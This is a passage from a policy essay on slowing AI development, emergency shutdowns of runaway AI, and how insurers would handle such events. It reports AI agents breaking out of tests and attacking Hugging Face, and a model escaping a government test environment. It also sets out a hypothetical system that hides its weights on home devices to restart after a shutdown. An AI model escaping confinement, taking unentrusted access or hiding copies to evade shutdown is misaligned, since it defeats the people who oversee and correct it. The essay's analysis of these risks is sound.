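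Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long American halt, but a much weaker one against a delay shorter than the American lead or an agreement that inspectors can check.

### What a year's delay would cost

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can deliver such cures, people will die if it is delayed who could otherwise have been saved.

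Bostrom puts this cost at the centre of his argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that successful superintelligence would cure ageing as well as disease. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the second figure being what they would have if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

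(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

But the world doesn't have to choose between launching now and never launching. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is p₀ now and would be p₁ after a year of safety work, and that a fraction d of people would die during that year. The delay raises average life expectancy if

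1 + (1 − d) × 1,400 × (1 − p₁) > 1,400 × (1 − p₀)

Bostrom's model treats everyone's yearly risk of death as 1 in 40, or 2.5%. This is too high for estimating how many people would die during a one-year delay, because most people alive today are not close to death. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The table shows how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk to break even at each death rate.

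| Risk if launched now | Reduction needed at 2.5% deaths a year | Reduction needed at 0.75% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

At a starting risk of 20% and the more realistic death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk down to about 19.5%. This seems achievable for a whole field in a year, but it isn't guaranteed. Christiano hopes that ARC's work over several years will reduce a 20% risk to about 19.6%.

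Bostrom also works out the best length of delay. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best wait is

t = ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r, where r = −ln(1 − g)

With his death rates and a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is about eight months if g is 10%, 3.2 years if g is 20%, and 2.6 years if g is 50%. The wait is short when progress is slow because waiting achieves little, and it shortens again when progress is very fast because waiting soon becomes unnecessary. Relatedly, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Developers' choices affect both the starting risk and how fast it falls.

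These calculations count only people alive now. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and anyone who gives them much weight should accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. Even then, waiting is risky because other disasters could happen in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) included those disasters and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

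In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than his 97% figure suggests. He recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then being ready to pause before deploying it.

This advice assumes that a developer can safely keep such a system without launching it. If a system can escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the developer may need to pause earlier than just before launch.

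The harm from a delay also depends on what the limit covers. During a pause on developing frontier models, hospitals and companies can continue to adopt existing ones, which most have not yet done widely. A broad freeze that included specialised medical AI would do much more harm. Most of the harm from any delay would fall on people who are old, ill or poor, because they have the least time to wait and the most to gain.

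### Power for the enforcers, and a jump when limits end

Limits need enforcement, which could itself be dangerous. Bostrom warns that the machinery for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. If governments exempted their own armed forces, AI work would move into military projects, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. A pause meant to be short could also become permanent.

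Limits may also protect whichever company is ahead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

But a race without limits would also concentrate power. A few companies already control the frontier, and whoever built superintelligence first might gain more power than any regulator has ever had. Rules can include safeguards against abuse, such as expiry dates, appeals to the courts and inspectors from several countries. These are fairly easy to attach to a waiting period under national law, but they would be much harder to maintain in a decades-long worldwide ban, with exceptional surveillance powers and no outside competitor to expose abuses.

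A limit could also cause problems when it ends. If a rule stopped large training runs but allowed work on chips and algorithms to continue, developers could resume with far better ones. Suppose that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and available compute grows 2.8-fold, in line with the figures given earlier. The first model after a one-year pause could have about 8 times as much effective compute as the last one before it, and after a three-year pause almost 600 times as much. Society would have had no experience with models between the two.

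This is a good argument against a pause that ends all at once. Regulators could raise the limit in steps and test the models at each step. They could also restrict research and chip production, though this would give the enforcers still more power. Short waiting periods largely avoid the problem because new models keep arriving.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. They want governments to reject non-proliferation and invest in resilience instead.

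Kapoor and Narayanan think non-proliferation can't work for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. If restrictions gain only a few months, they argue, governments should use that time to prepare for everyone having the capability.

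A world that relies on restrictions is also brittle, because a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat them. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, many services will depend on the same ones and share their flaws. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers would also have the access to find flaws in the models.

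Resilience means placing defences throughout society. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Software became safer because defenders used them too. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI, so they remain useful if predictions about AI prove wrong.

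Narayanan and Kapoor also object to calculations like the one above. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier cases, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Amodei took a similar view in January 2026, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he was convinced that AI companies had to slow down.

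The evidence that changed his mind is also the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They expected an unreliable system to fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The agents in the Hugging Face attack broke out of a test and took access that no one had entrusted to them. Resilience would still help against attacks like that one, but not against a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their measures, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

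Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, questions what "normal" means. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

Their objection to probabilities applies to both sides, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small enough to ignore. They favour policies that do little harm if their assumptions prove wrong. A short, reversible delay may meet that test better than publishing model weights, which nobody can take back.

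Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism is strongest against permanent control over who may build AI. It is weaker against limits that give defenders time, and they accept that government evaluations before release could provide that time if officials did them well. Governments can fund resilience while slowing frontier AI development. Resilience would be valuable even if the limits failed, so governments have no reason to wait for agreement on limits before funding it.

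### Which premises each kind of limit needs

The argument for a ceiling needs all four premises in a strong form. The argument for limits on pace and release can rest on weaker versions, but those limits also offer less protection.

| Premise | Ceiling | Pace limit | Release limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Catastrophe is a serious risk above a level that regulators can identify, or stay safely below | Rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely | Wide access to a particular model would enable serious harm |
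| Readiness | Safety methods need many more years | Months or a few years of extra work would noticeably reduce the risk | Developers need time to improve safeguards, or defenders need a head start |
| Compliance | Every country that could build such AI complies for as long as the ceiling stands | The leading developers comply, and rivals don't overtake them | Developers in one market comply, and no equivalent model is freely available |
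| Cost | The harm prevented outweighs the lost benefits and the dangers of long-term enforcement | Each year of delay reduces the risk by more than the break-even amount | The harm prevented outweighs the delay to users and the loss to open research |

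## Responding to a breach: emergency stops and their side effects

Even well-designed limits on AI can fail, so governments and companies need a plan for when they do. A containment event is either a serious breach of these limits or an emergency stop (a shutdown of models, data centres or networks) ordered to prevent or end such a breach.

A breach doesn't always lead to an emergency stop. For example, it may go unnoticed, or engineers may end it by changing a few passwords. A false alarm can also cause a stop, and hospitals and businesses that rely on the model then lose access to it even though no breach occurred.

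A full response involves detecting and confirming the breach, deciding what to do, isolating the system, shutting it down, and then recovering. Delay at the start makes the later steps harder, because the system may copy itself in the meantime and responders would then have to search more places for it.

### Detection

The developer usually has the best chance of noticing a breach, because it holds the logs and knows how the model normally behaves. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that if a system deliberately resists control, only developers are likely to stop it before it spreads beyond one data centre, unless regulation becomes much stronger. But the right people also have to understand the warning, and at OpenAI they did not before the attack on Hugging Face.

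RAND studied preparedness for loss of control in July 2025. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found gaps in three areas:

- Detection: experts do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Governments depend on tests and monitoring by developers, with few outside checks.
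- Escalation: companies' safety frameworks differ, and no clear threshold exists for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- Containment: firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and stronger measures may fail if the system has already gained control of significant resources.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They say developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures, while governments should protect whistleblowers, track compute and consider requiring incident reports.

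California and the European Union now require incident reports, which fill part of the first gap but do not determine who acts on a report or how.

### Confirmation

Serious breaches should be rare, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one day in 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of emergencies but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days it will produce about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so each alarm has about a 1% chance of being real.

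A second check with the same error rates raises that chance to about 50%, provided the two checks are independent. If both rely on the same logs or AI monitor, they can easily be wrong at the same time.

Investigators also need to establish who or what is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a US president's senior crisis advisers responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A government that mistook a runaway system's attack for a rival's could retaliate against a country that was also a victim.

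Companies and governments can prepare for some of this. In *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) suggest that the two plan together to agree on what information they would need and how to determine that a significant incident has occurred.

### Who decides

An engineer on duty can disconnect one model, but few people would want that engineer to decide whether to switch off a national network. Gruetzemacher proposes requiring higher authorities to approve more drastic measures, and says the harm needed to justify a measure should roughly match the harm the measure would do.

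Decision-makers also have to allow for doubt. If an alarm has probability p of being real, the breach would cause a loss L, and the stop would prevent a fraction e of that loss at a cost C, the stop is worthwhile on average when

p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose a breach would cost $200 billion and a $5 billion national shutdown would prevent half of that loss. The shutdown is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being real. A single alarm from the detector above would not justify it, but two independent ones would. If disconnecting one model for an hour cost $10 million and also prevented $100 billion in losses, a chance of 0.01% would be enough. Cheap, reversible steps can therefore be automatic, while expensive ones should wait for confirmation.

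Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction based on the cause of the incident. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems may interact too fast for people to intervene, much as automated trading can cause a sudden market crash. Automatic "circuit breakers", which stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have, suit this case because the problem stops once the systems are disconnected. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

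In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials would then escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. But responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to tell.

### Isolation, shutdown and the three classes of response

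Isolating a system cuts its connections to the outside world, while shutting it down stops it from computing. Isolation is often the better first step because it limits the damage while letting investigators examine what the system is doing.

Gruetzemacher uses "containment" in a narrower sense than the policy idea, to mean stopping an incident that is already under way. The measures target what an AI system needs to survive: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. They fall into three classes:

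| Class | Measures | Likely damage from the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, kill switches and isolation of particular systems, up to a single data centre | Limited, although the breach itself may still be costly |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, cutting off parts of the network, disabling robots | Severe economic damage, with supply chains at risk if the disruption lasts for days |
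| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production over wide areas | Catastrophic, probably harming billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water |

The step from Class 0 to Class 1 could be very large. An AI system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so officials might have to go from closing one building to disrupting much of a country's network. Class 1 also works only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control, so copies on home computers might survive.

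Class 2 is a last resort, for when people are about to lose control of their future. Gruetzemacher says the decision to use it requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but admits that officials may not be able to reach that confidence quickly. This is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on Class 2, because officials would have little time to gather the evidence they need.

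### RAND's assessment of global options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic options that governments might use against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. They were a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

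None of the three emergency stops was reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All carried great uncertainty and a risk of catastrophic side effects, possibly including nuclear retaliation. The internet consists of many separate networks with no central switch, so shutting it down completely would be nearly impossible without devastating the economy.

Two proposals would use AI against the rogue system, which sounds less destructive. A "hunter/killer" program would find and delete it, while another kind of program would multiply and compete with it for computing resources. Gruetzemacher warns that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so a failed response could leave two dangerous systems uncontained.

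Vermeer's findings are a good argument for investing in detection and isolation, because every remaining option may be terrible once a capable system has spread worldwide.

### Recovery

If a hostile system is still present when operators lift the restrictions and turn everything back on, they will face the original emergency again. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides pieces of its weights on many home devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the system and restarts it. This scenario is hypothetical, and the copy might run very slowly, but it shows why a lack of visible activity does not prove that a system is gone.

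Recovery from a small breach may mean rebuilding some machines and replacing passwords, as Hugging Face did. For a larger one, Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" with limited functions while engineers check them. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give more certainty, but few governments would accept the cost unless the incident had been close to an existential catastrophe.

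A quick recovery can still be a bad one. Emergency powers could outlast the emergency, or the only company still able to provide AI could gain a monopoly. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery that restored infrastructure but concentrated power would be inadequate.

### Why food, medicine and power supplies matter

A leader who expects a shutdown to leave cities without food or hospitals without electricity will hesitate to order one, even in a real emergency. Emergency food stocks, medicine reserves and backup power reduce that harm, so leaders are more likely to act when they need to. In the formula above, halving the harm from a shutdown halves how sure they must be that the danger is real.

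Gruetzemacher argues that these preparations could also deter a hostile AI system, which would have less reason to try to take control if it predicted that people would accept the disruption of a shutdown. This is speculative, because it assumes that the system plans ahead and tries to avoid being stopped. Deterrence also would not prevent an accident. But emergency supplies are worth having even if the deterrence argument is wrong, because they would also help during a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

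Food may be the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on this research. Other measures would make a shutdown easier to carry out. Power stations could have physical off switches that nobody can bypass remotely, and robots could stop working unless people regularly reauthorized them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of any competitive national AI strategy.

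### An illustration: ten days without a widely used model

Suppose a government finds evidence of a dangerous flaw in a popular AI model and orders it offline for ten days. The model handles 40% of the country's AI use. Other providers handle the remaining 60% and can increase their output by 15%, so they can take on 9% of total use, less than a quarter of what the country has lost. These figures, like those in the table below, are assumptions chosen to show how the effects would develop.

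Hospitals can still treat patients on the first day, but doctors have to write their own notes, and staff take longer to arrange appointments and send patients home. By the second week, delayed paperwork is keeping beds occupied and hospitals are postponing operations. Hospitals faced a real disruption to their office work in February 2024, when hackers disabled Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care.

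Most card payments continue, because moving money between banks doesn't require a large AI model. Fraud investigations and customer service slow down, and cautious banks wrongly block more payments. Some AI agents stop halfway through a task, so a customer may have paid for something that the agent never ordered.

Software companies lose more of their output because their engineers rely on AI to write and check code. Security fixes also take longer. Attackers who use other models can keep working at full speed, so a stop meant to improve safety may leave many systems more exposed.

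Logistics companies return to planning routes and filling in customs forms by hand. They may cope better than expected. When malware disabled the shipping company Maersk in 2017, staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. According to its chairman, manual work kept the fall in shipping volume to 20%. But Maersk's employees still knew how to work without the system, and companies that have replaced experienced staff with AI may not have people who do.

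The effects last longer than the shutdown. If a service leaves a fraction u of its normal work undone each day, and can later work faster than normal by a fraction c, clearing the backlog from a ten-day stop takes

10 × u ÷ c days

| Service | Work left undone each day | Extra capacity afterwards | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital administration | 15% | 5% | 30 days |
| Payment disputes and fraud checks | 10% | 10% | 10 days |
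| Software development | 50% | 10% | 50 days |
| Logistics | 20% | 10% | 20 days |

In this example, hospitals lose less work each day than logistics companies but take longer to recover because they have less spare capacity. The formula leaves out permanent losses, such as food that spoils or a patient whose condition worsens.

The government could soften the effects of an emergency stop by letting the developer switch customers to an older model, but this works only if the older model doesn't have the same flaw. Exempting hospitals would protect patients from the shutdown but keep a dangerous model running there. It is safer for essential services to keep a second provider and regularly practise working without AI.

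### Legal authority to order a shutdown

The United States has no federal law designed for taking an AI model offline in an emergency. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. It is doubtful whether this covers a data centre, or an accident with no foreign enemy.

A president who acted without clear authority might lose in court. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. But the first ruling against Truman came three weeks after the seizure, so a ten-day AI shutdown could be over before a judge decided whether it was legal. A developer might also comply voluntarily, especially if it shared the government's fears.

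The emergency orders in the draft SAFE AI Act would clarify the legal position. The European Commission can already order a provider to withdraw a model.

Britain has a more general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A severe AI breach could plausibly qualify, but a British order could not switch off servers in another country.

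### China's preparations

China has planned for loss of control since at least September 2024, when an official safety framework warned that future AI might copy itself and compete with people for control. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that a version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the newest framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

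Regulators issued more practical guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. These require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and call for users to have the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed embedded evaluators like Anthropic's, although its standards allow outside safety assessments.

In July, President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, so Xi's statement does not mean that Beijing shares the most pessimistic American views.

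China's preparations matter to other countries because its models can escape confinement too. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and the Chinese government could not recall downloaded copies in an emergency.

### The US–China incident hotline

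A breach in one country can quickly cause damage in another. If runaway agents on American servers attacked a Chinese power grid, the American government would want to explain that the attack was an accident, and the Chinese government would want the servers disconnected.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments confirming this in similar words. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

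It was unclear from the start which incidents the channel would cover, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

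Trust is also a problem, because a government that reports an accident reveals a weakness, and the other side may suspect that the report is a cover story. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Thorbecke wants direct channels between companies and researchers as well, which could be faster than going through governments.

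The arrangement also has to survive changes of leadership. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the two countries held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of US administration.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides honour the agreement, an AI accident is less likely to set off automatic retaliation. Before responding, officials would still need the hotline to find out what had happened.

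### Misuse of a shutdown power

A permanent power to switch off AI is open to the same favouritism as a power to block releases. A government might also use it to silence a model that gave unwelcome answers before an election. In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off almost all internet access for about five days during mass protests. As more people rely on AI for news and advice, governments could be similarly tempted to shut it down. Criminals or hostile states might fake a breach to provoke a damaging stop.

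The law can make abuse harder by defining what counts as an emergency, setting an early expiry date and requiring the government to publish its reasons. In January 2020, India's Supreme Court set similar limits on internet shutdowns, ruling that the authorities could not suspend access indefinitely and had to publish their orders so that people could challenge them. Indian authorities have still ordered many shutdowns since then.

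Too many checks on the power to order an emergency stop could make it useless against a fast-moving system. A reasonable compromise would let officials isolate one model for perhaps 48 hours on their own authority, and require a judge's approval for any longer or wider stop. The judge would need independent technical advice, because the agency seeking the order and the developer opposing it would each have a reason to present the evidence in their own favor.

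## How insurers would meet a containment event

After a serious breach or an emergency stop, many businesses would claim on their insurance at once. Insurers can pay most reliably when losses are countable, independent and bounded. Losses are countable if the insurer can estimate how often they happen and what they cost, independent if one policyholder's claim doesn't make another's more likely, and bounded if the insurer could pay for the worst plausible year.

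*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses a 1982 list by Baruch Berliner into six criteria. Besides the three above, losses must happen by chance, customers must be able to afford the premium, and nobody must gain by causing a loss on purpose.

### Why independence matters so much

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each year every policy has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is 10,000 × 1% × $1 million, or $100 million a year.

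If the losses are independent, the insurer will receive about 100 claims a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is

$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

A reserve of $130 million would therefore be enough in almost every year.

Now suppose a single cause triggers either all the losses or none. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

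The premium has to cover the expected loss and pay a return to the investors who provide the reserve. If they want 8% a year more than the reserve earns, the total premium is (L + 0.08 × R) ÷ 1.08, where L is the expected loss and R is the most the insurer must be able to pay.

| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss each year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $1 billion |
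| Amount the insurer must be able to pay | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly premium for each policy | $10,200 | $83,000 |

Few businesses would pay $83,000 a year to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Selling more policies doesn't help, because it increases the insurer's loss from a single disaster. Even a 1% correlation between any two policyholders' losses would raise the standard deviation of total losses from $10 million to about $100 million.

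Insurers use the word "accumulation" for many insured losses that arise together from one cause.

### How a containment event strains each condition

Insurers have few past AI claims to use in setting prices, and the technology changes quickly. Insurance Times quotes Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon as saying that cyber insurance prices are based on past claims and that underwriting runs on 12-month cycles. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during one cycle.

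Insurers find it harder to estimate losses when companies keep incidents secret. The Institute for Law & AI explains that early cyber insurers struggled to model losses because most companies did not have to report attacks and feared lawsuits or damage to their reputation if they did. Records of AI incidents help somewhat, but they don't show what each incident cost. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, which found that insurers' products matched the incidents poorly. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

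In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) considers the complaint about missing data misleading, because every new risk starts without any. He points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. This is a good reply for ordinary failures, but testing can't show how often governments will order an emergency stop, since that also depends on politics.

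The hardest condition for insurers to meet is that losses be independent, because many businesses rely on the same few models. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by selling policies in different regions, but companies in Florida and Finland may use the same model. An emergency stop of that model would affect all its users at once.

The possible losses are also very large. Trout puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and that of the faulty 2024 CrowdStrike software update at tens of billions. By comparison, the worldwide cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Every policy has a maximum payment, and customers bear any losses above it.

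An emergency stop also raises a problem of intent, because what is an accident for the customer may be the developer's choice. A policy that paid only after a government order would give the developer a reason to wait for one. If the policy also covered voluntary shutdowns, the developer might be tempted to withdraw a failing product at the insurer's expense.

### A breach and a stop, policy by policy

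A typical large business has several insurance policies, each covering a different kind of loss. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) compares what triggers the main types of policy and what they leave uncovered. The table applies similar distinctions to a containment event, although contracts vary and courts may read them differently.

| Policy | What it normally requires | Prospects after a breach | Prospects after an emergency stop |
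|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security event, such as unauthorised access | Good for the victim of an attack | Doubtful, because nobody attacked the customer |
| Business interruption | Lost income from a cause that the policy covers | Good, if it covers the attack | Depends on whether it covers suppliers and deliberate shutdowns |
| Professional liability | A client's loss from faulty advice or services | Good, if the breach made a service fail | Possible, if the firm had no other way to do the work |
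| General and product liability | Injury or physical damage | Good for a robot that hurts someone, but poor for purely financial loss | Poor, unless the stop leads to an injury |
| Directors' and officers' liability | A claim that managers failed in their duties | Possible, if shareholders sue after the share price falls | Possible, if they blame managers for relying on one model |
| Property | Physical damage | Good for a fire, unless the policy excludes cyber causes | Very poor, because the equipment still works |

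A company in Hugging Face's position in July would have a fairly simple cyber claim, since intruders broke into its servers and it had to rebuild some of them. The claim is harder if the policyholder's own AI agent causes the loss. Claims Journal describes a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. If the agent exploits a flaw and exposes private data, there is no outside attacker, and the agent may have had permission to be there. The insurer QBE told Claims Journal that its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some other insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed as a non-cyber event.

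Business interruption cover matters most in an emergency stop. Traditional versions are part of a property policy and require physical damage. Cyber policies can cover lost income without it, and some extend to failures at a supplier, but they may not cover losses when a supplier deliberately switches off a working system. The pandemic showed how much depends on the wording. Most American courts held that government closure orders did not cause the physical loss or damage that the policies required. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court ruled in policyholders' favour on several policies that were worded differently.

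Professional liability claims could follow more slowly. For example, an accountant who missed a tax deadline because a model was offline might have to compensate a client. The accountant's insurer would ask whether a careful firm would have had a backup.

### War, infrastructure and government orders

Even if a policy covers a loss, an exclusion may remove it. Three common types matter here.

War exclusions became controversial after NotPetya, which several governments blamed on Russia. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023, and the two sides later settled. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

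A runaway AI agent isn't a state, so a war exclusion shouldn't apply to an accident it causes. But insurers may delay payment while investigators work out whether a government was behind the incident. If a government sabotaged a rival's data centre, as in the MAIM strategy, the exclusion would be much more likely to apply.

Infrastructure exclusions remove cover for losses caused by failures of electricity, telecommunications or the internet outside the policyholder's control. Insurers could use them to reject many claims if officials shut down part of the network to contain an AI system. It is less clear whether the exclusions would apply if only a single AI model were shut down. Its provider might count as an ordinary technology supplier today, but as more of the economy comes to depend on it, insurers could reclassify it as infrastructure.

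Government-action exclusions are the most direct threat to claims after an emergency stop. They typically bar claims for losses caused by seizure or confiscation, and some also name shutdowns ordered by a public authority. Insurers could then pay one customer and refuse another with identical losses if the first customer's developer withdrew its model voluntarily and the second's waited for an order.

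The victim of a breach is therefore likely to be better insured than a business that loses access to AI in an emergency stop. That gives businesses a financial reason to oppose a stop, even one that would protect them from a worse breach.

### Silent cover, exclusions and policies written for AI

A policy provides silent cover for AI losses if it neither mentions nor excludes them but might still pay for them. Cyber losses had the same problem. After the NotPetya cyberattack, companies claimed under policies written without cyberattacks in mind, and Lloyd's then required insurers to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly.

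Those reforms may already have removed some silent cover for AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, treats AI as a kind of software in its standard cyber clauses. A property policy that excludes all losses caused by computer systems should therefore exclude losses caused by AI.

American insurers now have exclusions that name AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced three for general liability insurance on 1 January 2026. All three concern generative AI, which produces content such as text, images or software:

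- CG 40 47 removes claims for injury and property damage, as well as claims such as defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the second group.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so their existence does not show how many policies contain them. The exclusions also do not change a company's cyber policy.

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further in late 2025 with form PC 51380, an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with insurers' public documents and judged that this form excluded 39 of them. They counted only three for the Verisk forms but warned that a broad reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more. Berkley has filed a separate exclusion for general liability. Other companies with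 their own filings include AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead of adding exclusions, Claims Journal reported in August. But Jenny Soubra of Verisk said that some insurers were discussing targeted exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations. These exclusions would remove much of the cover customers would need in a containment event.

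Meanwhile, specialist insurers sell policies written for AI. The table gives examples from Zhu and from Leung and colleagues.

| Seller | Main cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than its developer guaranteed | On sale since 2018 |
| Armilla | Errors, false outputs and failures of AI agents | Launched in April 2025, with a limit of $25 million since January 2026 |
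| AIUC | False outputs, copyright claims and data leaks from AI agents | Up to $50 million, linked to an audit |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | On sale since January 2026 |
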